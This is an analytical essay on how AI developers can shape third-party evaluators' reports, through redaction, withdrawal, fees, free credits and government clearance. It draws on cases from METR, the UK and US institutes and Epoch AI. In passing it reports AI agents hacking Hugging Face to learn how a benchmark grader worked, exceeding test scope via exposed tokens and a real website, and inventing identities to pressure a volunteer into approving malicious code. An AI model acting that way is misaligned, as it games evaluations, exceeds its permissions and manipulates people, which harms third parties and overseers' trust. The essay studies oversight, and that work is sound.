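METR tried a different process with four companies at once. Between February and March 2026 it assessed risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and in May it published the results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the procedure:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information.
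2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company approved the non-public information about itself that METR could disclose. It could redact a fact or have METR present it anonymously.
4. METR wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve.
5. One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. It told them that this was a notice and not a request for approval, though it made minor edits for accuracy or to add information after they commented.
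6. METR published the report with a redaction statement.

A company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of any non-public information about itself.

Under this process, a company could stop METR from disclosing facts such as an internal measurement, but not from stating conclusions it drew from everything it had seen. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, in which companies had to approve certain reports.

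The right to leave weakens that protection because companies could apparently still withdraw after METR had prepared the private reports. A company that received an alarming report could therefore have foreseen roughly what METR would publish and withdrawn. METR acknowledges that any company could have left partway through for any reason. The possibility of withdrawal could also affect negotiations over redactions, since an evaluator that insists on disclosing one fact may lose the company's participation altogether.

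In the redaction statement, METR wrote that the companies had removed no other information important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR would have "qualified" this statement, or added a note in the text, only for redactions that it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It calls this a subjective judgement, and admits that it did not qualify the statement when companies removed some interesting details supporting its key claims.

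An unqualified statement means that METR would have reached the same conclusions from the published evidence and the explicit notes. The companies may still have removed a lot. For example, a vivid incident might not affect METR's conclusion if METR had already seen ten others like it, but it could be the one detail that would have persuaded a sceptical reader.

METR also disclosed that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main conclusions. It lists these omissions among the effects of its need for good working relationships with companies, and it doesn't mention holding flattering claims to the same standard, though any careful author drops claims that are hard to defend. It also tried not to invite prominent comparisons between the companies, which readers might well have wanted. Evaluators can evidently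 soften a text before review, even when no company has a veto.

Because a company could withdraw without the report disclosing it, readers also cannot be sure that the report names every company that took part. METR's report names four companies, while its "About" page says that METR has partnered with those four and Amazon "to pilot frontier risk assessments". The page may be referring to a different project, so it is not evidence that Amazon withdrew from the exercise, but readers could not tell from the report whether it had.

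METR acknowledged these weaknesses. It stood by its conclusions but wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability and that future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

### The terms of the autumn 2026 assessment

METR's next exercise ran from August to October 2026 and covered Anthropic alone. As in the pilot, Anthropic could redact non-public information. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

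METR presents these disclosure rights in its posts as part of its general approach to transparency. It says its page "Our approach to working with AI companies" covers projects "that the public might rely on to understand risks". But in the notes on its OpenAI evaluations, METR had warned the public against relying on it for formal oversight.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's team had received employee-like access, and news outlets reported that Anthropic had no veto. Five days later, METR published a review over which Anthropic did have a veto. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that Anthropic had engaged them before the announcement, so the new terms did not apply. They add that Anthropic made no redactions, and that they made minor changes after its feedback but did not change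 their conclusions. Without their note, a reader who had followed the news would have assumed that Anthropic had no veto over this review.

Press descriptions of the new right were also too narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic could require redactions of "certain sensitive findings". METR stated that the right covers *any* non-public information, which could include most of what its staff saw.

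| METR publication | Developer's rights over the text | What METR disclosed about their use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review | Review before publication under an NDA | Anthropic made no modifications |
| March 2026 review | Redaction and veto | METR rephrased one minor criticism |
| May 2026 review | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redaction of non-public information, silent exit, one week's notice | Companies removed some supporting detail |
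| Review of 20 October 2026 | Redaction and veto | No redactions, minor changes after feedback |
| Assessment of 5 November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed almost nothing while it held a veto but removed a lot after giving it up. The most likely explanation is that METR had much deeper access by the autumn and so had far more confidential material to write about. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much a developer interferes.

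The greater access also let METR publish facts that Anthropic's own report had left out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one example. In August Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

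The public sentence fairly reported Anthropic's best guess, but without the doubt in the private version, readers could think Anthropic was comfortably below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could publish this disagreement even though Anthropic had the right to redact the evidence.

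### The limits of a redaction statement

Public auditors have a rule about telling readers when they have left information out, and METR's redaction statements serve a similar purpose. In the longer November assessment, METR states that it has described every redaction important to its conclusions, either in a table or in the text. It also warns that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic asked it to remove.

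Even a clear description of what was redacted may not help readers much. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. If a table lists an internal measurement but Anthropic has removed the result, readers can't interpret it themselves and can only adopt METR's interpretation.

The statement also depends on METR's view of what is important, because METR asks whether *its* findings depended on the removed evidence. Another expert, with a different theory of how AI progress might get out of control, could conclude that a redaction METR thought minor was crucial.

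Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that it is premature to talk of third parties "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims, because the science of loss-of-control risk is still young. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Financial auditors can call an omitted invoice immaterial because accountants broadly agree on what a balance sheet should contain. Evaluators of frontier AI have no comparable agreement, so others need to see the evidence and argue about it.

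Anthropic answers that publishing some of this evidence would help malicious actors or competitors. If so, a redaction statement is useful, because without one readers would not know that evidence was missing or whether it mattered. But the statement is a poor substitute for evidence that Anthropic could safely have published.

### What softening and silence do to a reader's estimate

A developer that gets bad news softened misleads readers differently from one that withdraws. A hypothetical example with 1,000 models shows the difference.

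Suppose an outside evaluator examines 1,000 models, of which 200 are dangerous. It reports an adverse finding for 80% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, for 10% of the safe ones. So 160 dangerous models and 80 safe ones get adverse findings, while the other 40 dangerous models and 720 safe ones get favourable findings. If the evaluator publishes everything, a model with a favourable report has a 40 in 760 chance of being dangerous, or 5.3%.

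In one version of the example, developers use their influence over the text to turn half of the adverse findings into favourable ones. In another, they do not change the text but withdraw in 75% of the cases where the finding is adverse, and the evaluator publishes nothing about those models.

| What a reader sees | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable report, no interference | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
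| Adverse report, no interference | 160 | 80 | 66.7% |
| Favourable report, half of adverse findings softened | 120 | 760 | 13.6% |
| Favourable report, 75% of adverse findings suppressed | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| Silence after a known engagement, 75% of adverse findings suppressed | 120 | 60 | 66.7% |

Softening makes every favourable report less trustworthy. Readers who don't know about it will still believe that the risk is 5.3%, when it is 13.6%. Those who know can correct their estimate, but they have to apply the higher figure to all 880 favourable reports, including the 760 on safe models, because they can't tell which reports the developers changed.

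Withdrawal, like a veto used only on the worst reports, leaves each favourable report as reliable as before but distorts the overall picture. The evaluator publishes 820 reports, of which 60 (about 7%) are adverse, although it actually reached adverse findings in 24% of cases. A government that used the published reports to decide whether the industry needed regulation would badly underestimate the problem.

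A reader who knows that the evaluator examined a particular model but sees no report can infer most of what the withdrawal hid. In this example, a missing report implies a 66.7% chance of danger, the same as an adverse report. The reader has good reason to worry about the model but still doesn't learn what the danger is.

If nobody announced the engagements, readers cannot tell the 180 withdrawn models from models that no outsider ever tested. Suppose there are 1,000 untested models, of which 20% are dangerous. A model without a report then has a 320 in 1,180 chance of being dangerous, or about 27%. That is only a little above the rate for all models, so readers now learn almost nothing from the lack of a report.

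Real withdrawals can have innocent causes, such as a cancelled model or a shortage of staff. If 10% of the favourable findings also went unpublished for such reasons, the chance of danger after a known engagement would fall from 66.7% to about 48%. It would fall further if, before releasing a model, developers usually fixed the dangers that evaluators found. A developer with an innocent reason for withdrawing would want to explain it, and ideally to let the evaluator confirm it.

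### Making a withdrawal visible

A redaction can leave a visible mark in a report, and the evaluator can describe it. When an engagement ends silently, nothing is published, so readers can notice only if somebody announced the engagement before its result was known. Evaluators' normal confidentiality rules discourage such announcements. When METR has access to an unreleased model, it tells only the researchers directly involved who the developer is. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its posts, doesn't show engagements that end without a publication.

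Some of Anthropic's agreements made it easier for readers to notice a vetoed review. For the March and May 2026 reviews, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, at any point in the process, that it was reviewing the reports. Anthropic could still have vetoed the result, but if METR had disclosed the review, people would have asked what happened to it. The silent exit in the Frontier Risk Report protected readers less in this respect, even though METR had more editorial freedom over that report.

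In October 2026, three weeks before METR's results appeared, Anthropic announced the work and said that METR would publish the results. After that, people would have noticed if Anthropic had stopped publication. But METR's staff had already been working at Anthropic for about nine weeks, since 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If the work had collapsed in September, the public might never have heard of it.

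Developers can reasonably object to announcing every engagement, because competitors who learn that an evaluator has begun testing an unreleased model may infer that a launch is near. The objection is weaker for assessments of a whole company. METR designed the Frontier Risk Report process to be repeated periodically, independent of model releases, so an evaluator could name the participants at the start of each round without revealing anyone's launch schedule. If a participant were then missing from the published report, readers would know which company to ask.

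## Payment, free access and the evaluator's need to be invited back

An evaluator with complete control over its text may still write to keep the developer's goodwill. Most evaluators want to test the next model too, and the developer chooses whom to invite. The developer may also pay the evaluator or give it free use of its models, and some of the evaluator's staff may own shares in the developer. All of these interests can affect a report before the developer reads it, and a list of the developer's review rights would not include them.

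| Source of influence | What a reader would need to know |
|---|---|
| Fees | Whether the developer paid, and what share of the evaluator's income it provides |
| Free model credits | Their approximate value, and whether the evaluator may use them for other work |
| Early access | What the evaluator asked for, what it received, and whether the developer could withdraw it |
| Staff ties | Whether anyone who wrote or approved the report owns shares in the developer, recently worked there or is discussing a job |
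| Future work | Whether the developer has already committed to it, or will decide after seeing the report |

### Fees that don't depend on the result

OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, though some decline. The company says that no payment depends on the results, which rules out the crudest kind of influence, a bonus for a favourable report. It offers to pay because it wants the organisations that test its models to be well funded, which is reasonable, since an evaluator without generous donors can't work for nothing.

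An evaluator that hopes for more work has a financial interest in the result even if its fee is fixed. Suppose it earns $200,000 per assessment and hopes to do four more for the same developer. If it believes a harsh report would cut its chance of getting that work from 90% to 60%, the report has an expected cost of $240,000. That is more than the current fee, even though no contract ties payment to the result. Even a developer that would happily rehire a critic will get milder reports if evaluators believe it wouldn't.

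Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends charging for evaluations. Apollo generally asks for fair market value because it wants evaluation to develop like larger, established industries. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, and it does not accept miscellaneous grants or investments from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

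The ban on side grants is probably the more important of these rules, because a developer could otherwise pay an ordinary fee for the test and give the evaluator a much larger research grant. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Andersen also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud.

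SecureBio asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and accepts no funding for others. It discloses the funding, or the lack of it, in every public report. Disclosing a lack of funding is useful because a report that doesn't mention money may come from a paid evaluator whose contract, like some of OpenAI's, requires its terms to be kept secret.

Irregular doesn't appear to have published a comparable policy on pay or conflicts. Holmes's *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* describes it as a two-year-old startup that specialises in testing AI models. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that it has run cybersecurity tests on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Working with several developers makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them, but a reputation for harsh public reports could put them all off. Developers have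 a good reason to hire a tester that finds security flaws, since attackers may otherwise find them, but they have less reason to want the flaws published.

### Free credits and staff ties

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" that they provide. Developers charge for the use of their models by the token, which is a fragment of text. METR uses the free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens used to test the developer's own model are hardly a gift, because the evaluation requires access to that model. Tokens for METR's other work resemble a donation, because they save it money that it would otherwise have to raise.

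METR discloses the free tokens it receives next to its statement about funding, but doesn't give their value. OpenAI lists credits for model use as a form of compensation. The same arrangement could therefore count as unpaid in METR's terms and paid in OpenAI's. An evaluator that used $3 million worth of free tokens a year could truthfully write that it had received no money from the developer, but the statement would mislead most readers.

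Personal ties are harder to see. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some assessors will come from AI companies and may still hold shares that they can't yet sell. Apollo removes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from the evaluation of that developer. METR can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, which a ban on company money alone would allow. It also promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose any remaining ones in the assessments they affect.

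Koivula and Tlaie also worry about assessors who later take jobs at the companies they assessed. A recusal rule based on financial interests could miss this conflict, because an assessor who hopes to join a developer may not own any of its shares.

Readers mostly have to trust the evaluator to decide which ties to mention. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) assigns levels of secrecy to subjects that include funding and relationships with AI laboratories. Some of this secrecy is probably harmless, as when a donor wants to stay anonymous. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes that evaluators at minimum "signal any potential conflicts of interest". A signal alone would tell readers that a tie exists, but they would also need to know roughly how large it is.

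### What refusing payment leaves in place

METR says that independent funding is crucial to its choice of research and is part of how it keeps that research accurate. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments for this funding in six months. If a developer stopped working with METR, METR could still pay its staff, whereas an evaluator that depended on that developer's fees might have to close.

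METR would lose access, however, which much of its work requires. Its list of posts includes seven pieces of work on Anthropic and three on OpenAI between October 2025 and early November 2026. METR said that the new money from donors would fund risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents, among other things, and some of this work needs developers' cooperation. Even a developer that has never paid METR could therefore make it harder for METR to raise money by denying it access. METR has acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affects what it publishes.

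An evaluator can be unpaid and still depend on the developer, as one of METR's investigations in the summer of 2026 shows. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, investigated without pay. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits, agreed beforehand to answer seven questions, and gave OpenAI redaction rights. They stated that nothing important to their conclusions had been cut.

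Their account, which runs to more than 90 pages, shows that the break-in was reconnaissance within a much larger project, in which the agents were trying to work out how a benchmark's grader would judge them. The account is good evidence that dependence on access doesn't always produce timid reports. But the break-in was already public, so OpenAI would have looked worse if it had refused to cooperate. It would have had less to lose by refusing an investigation into an incident that nobody outside the company knew about.

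How much an evaluator risks by publishing bad news depends on its terms of access as well as on money. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024) noted that METR had compute credits from developers but did not yet have formal commitments about access. One evaluator might have a three-year contract that guarantees its fee and access, while another takes no money but waits for an invitation before each launch. If both publish a harsh report in the first year, the paid evaluator loses nothing until its contract comes up for renewal, but the unpaid one might not be invited to test the next model. In this respect the paid evaluator is more independent, although the word "unpaid" suggests otherwise.

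A well-known evaluator has some protection even without a contract, because journalists and other researchers would probably notice if a developer dropped it after a critical report. An obscure evaluator has less protection, and one whose work nobody announced has almost none. Evaluators can test a released model without an invitation, but those tests come too late to warn people before launch.

### OpenAI's review of outside testing in August 2026

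Developers also set the conditions for outside testing. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would review its approach to third-party testing after its models went beyond the intended limits of two outside tests.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave the models internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would. It found 19 events outside the scope of the tests, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of them, the model used an access token that another laboratory's agent had left exposed. Irregular meant to keep its tests offline but misconfigured the environment. It also gave a fictional target a name that matched a real domain, and a model exploited the real website.

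The announcement itself introduced no new rules. OpenAI said that in the coming weeks it would review

- how it identifies higher-risk evaluations and agrees their scope
- how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards
- what it expects of evaluators on isolation, the handling of credentials, monitoring and when to stop a test
- how evaluators should report and escalate incidents.

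It did not mention payment or publication terms. Stricter conditions are reasonable after a test has ended in an attack on a real website. But they also give a developer more occasions to refuse an evaluator's requests, and a refusal can change the result. An evaluator that has to leave the safeguards on may measure the safeguards instead of the model. SecureBio deals with this by asking for versions without safety filters, disclosing which configurations it received, and saying so in its public report if it thinks the access was insufficient.

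### How OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public

Secrecy about a sponsor can mislead readers even when the sponsor has no power over the findings. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 scored less than 2% on it. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of just over 25%. The same day, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI in a new version of its paper for its support in creating the benchmark. The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI.

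*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, complained that contractors who worked on the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. They had signed NDAs and avoided discussing the problems by email to keep the problems from leaking to AI companies, among others. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions.

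The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement and received it only shortly before o3 launched. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, wrote in reply to the LessWrong post that the contract had also prevented Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's access to the data.

The contract does not fully explain why many of the mathematicians never learned that an AI company was sponsoring the work. By Epoch AI's account, it was always free to tell them this, as long as it didn't name OpenAI. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch AI had told some of them about the funding, but not systematically. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it had told only the contributors who explicitly asked.

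Epoch AI was free to test any model on the problems and publish the results, so a statement limited to OpenAI's rights over published results would have looked reassuring. It would have left out the most important fact for readers of the 25% score, that OpenAI had the questions and answers and its competitors did not. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Commenters on LessWrong replied that OpenAI could still use the benchmark to choose between experimental versions of a model, which could raise the score without any training on the problems. Nothing in Epoch AI's statements suggests that OpenAI cheated. Epoch AI's lead mathematician personally believed the score, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

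In June 2025 Epoch AI committed to keeping ownership of its future benchmarks and giving AI companies equal access to them. It also promised to tell all contributors about funders and to name the funders whenever it released a benchmark. It acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in the FrontierMath scores of OpenAI's models. It was also considering whether to test models before their release, but worried that NDAs would stop it from sharing what it learned.

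Epoch AI continued to work for OpenAI and now discloses this work. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two OpenAI projects for 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data. The questions Epoch AI asks itself before accepting a client now include editorial independence, which was not on the list Sevilla published in 2025. The page also discloses that Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

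Epoch AI discloses amounts for most large donations but not for clients, so readers can see that OpenAI pays it but not whether losing that money would matter. A commenter on LessWrong estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make. If OpenAI paid close to the upper figure, it was a major source of income for Epoch AI, whose main donor gave it $4.1 million in April 2024.

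### A pooled fund to separate the payer from the evaluator

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is roughly $10 million to $50 million for a company that spends between $19 billion and $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors and, after a set period, rotate those who work with a single company.

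Under this plan, a developer could no longer reward an assessor for a mild report by paying it for another. If the developer cut its contribution in retaliation for a critical report, all the assessors would share the loss, so the one that wrote the report would have less to fear. Assessors would still depend on the industry as a whole, because the companies would supply most of the money. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, convene the founding members and provide the first funding. The nonprofit would need to be able to choose assessors whom the contributors dislike.

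Access is a separate problem. Koivula and Tlaie argue that assessors must have enough of it, and suggest encrypted analysis and secure testing environments to protect the developer's secrets. They also want a protected channel for reporting interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. Secure environments would make it safer for a developer to admit an assessor, but would not oblige it to do so. If the fund chose a strict assessor and the developer refused to share its unreleased model, the assessor would be paid but unable to test the model. To prevent this, companies joining the fund would have to agree to admit any qualified assessor it chose, on terms they could not change after an unwelcome report.

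## What government institutes disclose about developers' review of their reports

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are publicly funded, so they don't depend on fees from the developers they test, though they still need those developers to give them access to unreleased models. The institutes often tell readers what access they received, but it is much harder to find out whether the developer could change their reports.

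### The joint reports of 2024

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, as they were then called, jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their report four weeks later. They wrote that they had shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the model's release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They didn't state whether Anthropic had read a draft of the report, had proposed changes or had the right to remove anything.

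Anthropic knew at least some of the findings four weeks before the public did, so it had time to dispute them while the institutes were still writing. Sharing findings does not by itself give a developer a right to review the report, and developers need to hear about weaknesses early enough to fix them. The report mentions the institutes' agreements with developers only once, where the institutes plan further tests "as enabled by their agreements with leading AI companies," and it does not describe what those agreements contain.

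If Anthropic did comment, its comments don't seem to have softened the findings much. The UK institute tested the new model with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards) that it had developed against the previous version of Sonnet. On harmful requests from a public test set, the new model complied 77.8% of the time on a single attempt and complied with 97.8% of the requests at least once in five attempts. The institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop determined actors.

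Both institutes added that this was consistent with earlier research on other public AI systems. The context is useful and Anthropic would have welcomed it, though the institutes may well have included it unprompted. METR's notes on its OpenAI evaluations address doubts about the developer's influence by stating whether OpenAI's review changed the conclusions or tone, but the joint report includes no such statement.

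The report also omits the UK institute's findings on the model's biological capabilities. The institute said it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time" and gave no reason. It may have feared helping someone make a weapon, or Anthropic or a security agency may have objected. The US institute did publish biology results, from a public set of multiple-choice questions. The model did worse than human experts on most of them, but with software tools it slightly outperformed the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Readers can't tell whether the UK institute's findings were more worrying, but they know the findings exist, which they wouldn't if the institute had said nothing.

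The institutes were more open about the role of other government bodies. The UK institute disclosed that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had suggested new items and rewordings for a private set of questions about criminal activity. A month later, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote in their report on OpenAI's o1 that specialists from the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency had reviewed transcripts of the model's attempts at hacking tasks. The institutes had again shared their initial findings with the developer before release, and the biology results again came only from the US institute.

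A government can also change a text after publication. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the web summary from US AISI and UK AISI, is marked "Released November 19, 2024, Updated March 20, 2025" but does not explain what changed. The update may have been trivial, such as a repaired link, but a statement about who reviewed a report before publication would not cover an edit made four months later.

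### Recent British reports

AISI now has deeper access than most outsiders, and it says so. On 1 December 2026 it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), about a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The designers had deliberately not planted a way to break in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI cautions in the abstract that it tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't reflect public use. It doesn't state there whether OpenAI saw the text, though few abstracts would include this.

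It is hard to guess which way OpenAI would have wanted to edit such a report, because the result is alarming but also advertises the models' skill to buyers of security software. On the report's web page, AISI credits its Cyber and Autonomous Systems team but doesn't name individual authors, so a reader of that page can't check whether any of them used to work for OpenAI.

AISI wrote at more length about its July 2026 tests, which had helped prompt OpenAI's review of outside testing. Its *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer into approving malicious code for a public software project. AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing. It also planned an independent review by METR and promised to keep investigating with Anthropic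 and OpenAI. It did not say whether either company had read or commented on the post.

That omission matters because AISI reminds readers at least three times that the test conditions differed from public use. The point is true and important, and a careful author might well repeat it. But Anthropic and OpenAI would also have wanted readers to remember it, as would AISI, which had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour as it happened. AISI admitted this, but it was still describing its own mistakes. METR's review could therefore add something that neither AISI nor the developers can provide, although METR also relies on both companies for access.

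Some evidence suggests that AISI can publish bad news without losing its access. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Two months later, it published results for GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off. OpenAI evidently didn't end the relationship over the September finding, but we can't tell from one example how it would respond to a finding that threatened a launch.

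### What the agreements leave open

In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reports that the institute also intended to work with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. An institute that sees giving such feedback as its main job may consider it a success when the developer fixes a problem, even if the public never hears about it.

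Britain's arrangements are also voluntary. AISI describes "ongoing voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI", a research memorandum with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026. The British government's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI covered cooperation with AISI, investment in data centres and the use of AI in public services.

A memorandum of understanding usually records what two organisations hope to do together and seldom binds them legally. Someone reading a test report would need more specific terms, which probably belong in a separate access or confidentiality agreement:

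- whether the developer sees a draft, and how long it has to respond
- what it may have removed, and on what grounds
- whether the institute may tell readers about a removal
- whether the developer can end the institute's access during a dispute
- whether the terms themselves are confidential.

The Claude 3.5 Sonnet report answers none of these questions. OpenAI's published contract excerpts don't answer them either, since a government could have negotiated different terms.

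US law protects a developer's trade secrets regardless of the agreement's terms. A federal employee who discloses them without authority commits a crime and can lose their job. CAISI staff therefore have a reason to let a developer check a draft even if the developer has no contractual right to see it.

### An institute's report and a developer's summary

Both institutes tested OpenAI's o3. AISI's blog lists a post about its evaluation of o1 but none about o3, so readers may have to rely on OpenAI's system card to learn what AISI found about o3, and OpenAI has the final say over that card.

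AISI's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much a summary can leave out. AISI reported that the model was the first to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. A developer could accurately write that government testers had seen its model complete the whole attack if it wanted to impress customers, or that the model had failed in most attempts if it wanted to reassure regulators. Readers need the institute's numbers to see what each summary omits.

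A short summary can still be blunt if the evaluator writes it. In their web summary of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet tests, US AISI and UK AISI left out the 97.8% figure but wrote that attackers could "routinely" get around the safeguards. A developer could instead have written that its safeguards were about as vulnerable as those of other public systems, which the full report would also have supported.

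Developers can also leave out the institutes' disclaimers. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release." If a developer's launch document mentions government testing without that warning, readers may think that two governments approved the model. In this case, the institutes published their report four weeks after the launch, so readers could have had that impression until then.

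### Tests that need nobody's consent

Anyone can download the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 model, so CAISI ran it on cloud processors with DeepSeek's recommended settings. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out errors in its set-up. DeepSeek could not withdraw access and had no need for a confidentiality agreement, so it had no obvious way to obtain a review right.

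The government did have an interest in the results of such tests. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reports that the Trump administration ordered an earlier comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. Three DeepSeek models trailed four American models on almost every benchmark. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the comparison an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates".

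Lutnick may not have changed a word of the report, but the administration could influence what the public learned by ordering the comparison, and he could influence it by telling people what the comparison meant. The choice of measures also affects what the public learns. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, CAISI measured how often the answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points. The answers matched about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. This is a reasonable thing to measure, but a government with different concerns might have measured something else.

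Others can repeat tests of open models, which gives readers a good defence against this kind of influence. CAISI estimated that the best American models lead the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months. AISI found that on cyber tasks DeepSeek V4-Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The two institutes measured different things, so neither figure refutes the other, but someone who saw both would be less likely to treat "eight months" as settled. Outsiders can't repeat AISI's Zero Energy tests unless OpenAI switches off the safeguards for them.

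### Government clearance as a separate review right

*Government clearance* is the power of a minister, agency head or security service to see, change or stop an institute's text, and is separate from any right the developer holds. AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI belongs to NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce. Staff at both institutes publish on behalf of a department whose political head is accountable for it, whereas METR can publish without asking a minister. Neither the Claude 3.5 Sonnet report nor AISI's incident post names who cleared it or shows any sign that a politician changed it.

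| Who might change the text | What they might want to change | How readers could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Trade secrets, errors or embarrassing results | The institute discloses it, or someone obtains the correspondence |
| A minister or agency head | The timing, or findings that complicate government policy | Questions from legislators, or an information request |
| A security agency | Details that would help attackers or reveal its own methods | Probably only if the institute discloses it |

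Freedom of information law gives anyone the right to request recorded information from the British department or NIST, but not from a private nonprofit. That information could include an agreement with a developer or the developer's comments on a draft. But the exemptions are wide. Britain protects information that an authority obtained from someone else in confidence, and it can protect commercial interests when secrecy serves the public better than disclosure.

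An agreement may be easier to get disclosed than the confidential information it protects. In 2006 a British tribunal held that Derry City Council had not "obtained" its contract with Ryanair from the airline, because the two had negotiated it together, so the exemption for confidential information didn't apply. The same argument could apply to AISI's testing agreements, although the department could still cite commercial interests or national security to withhold them.

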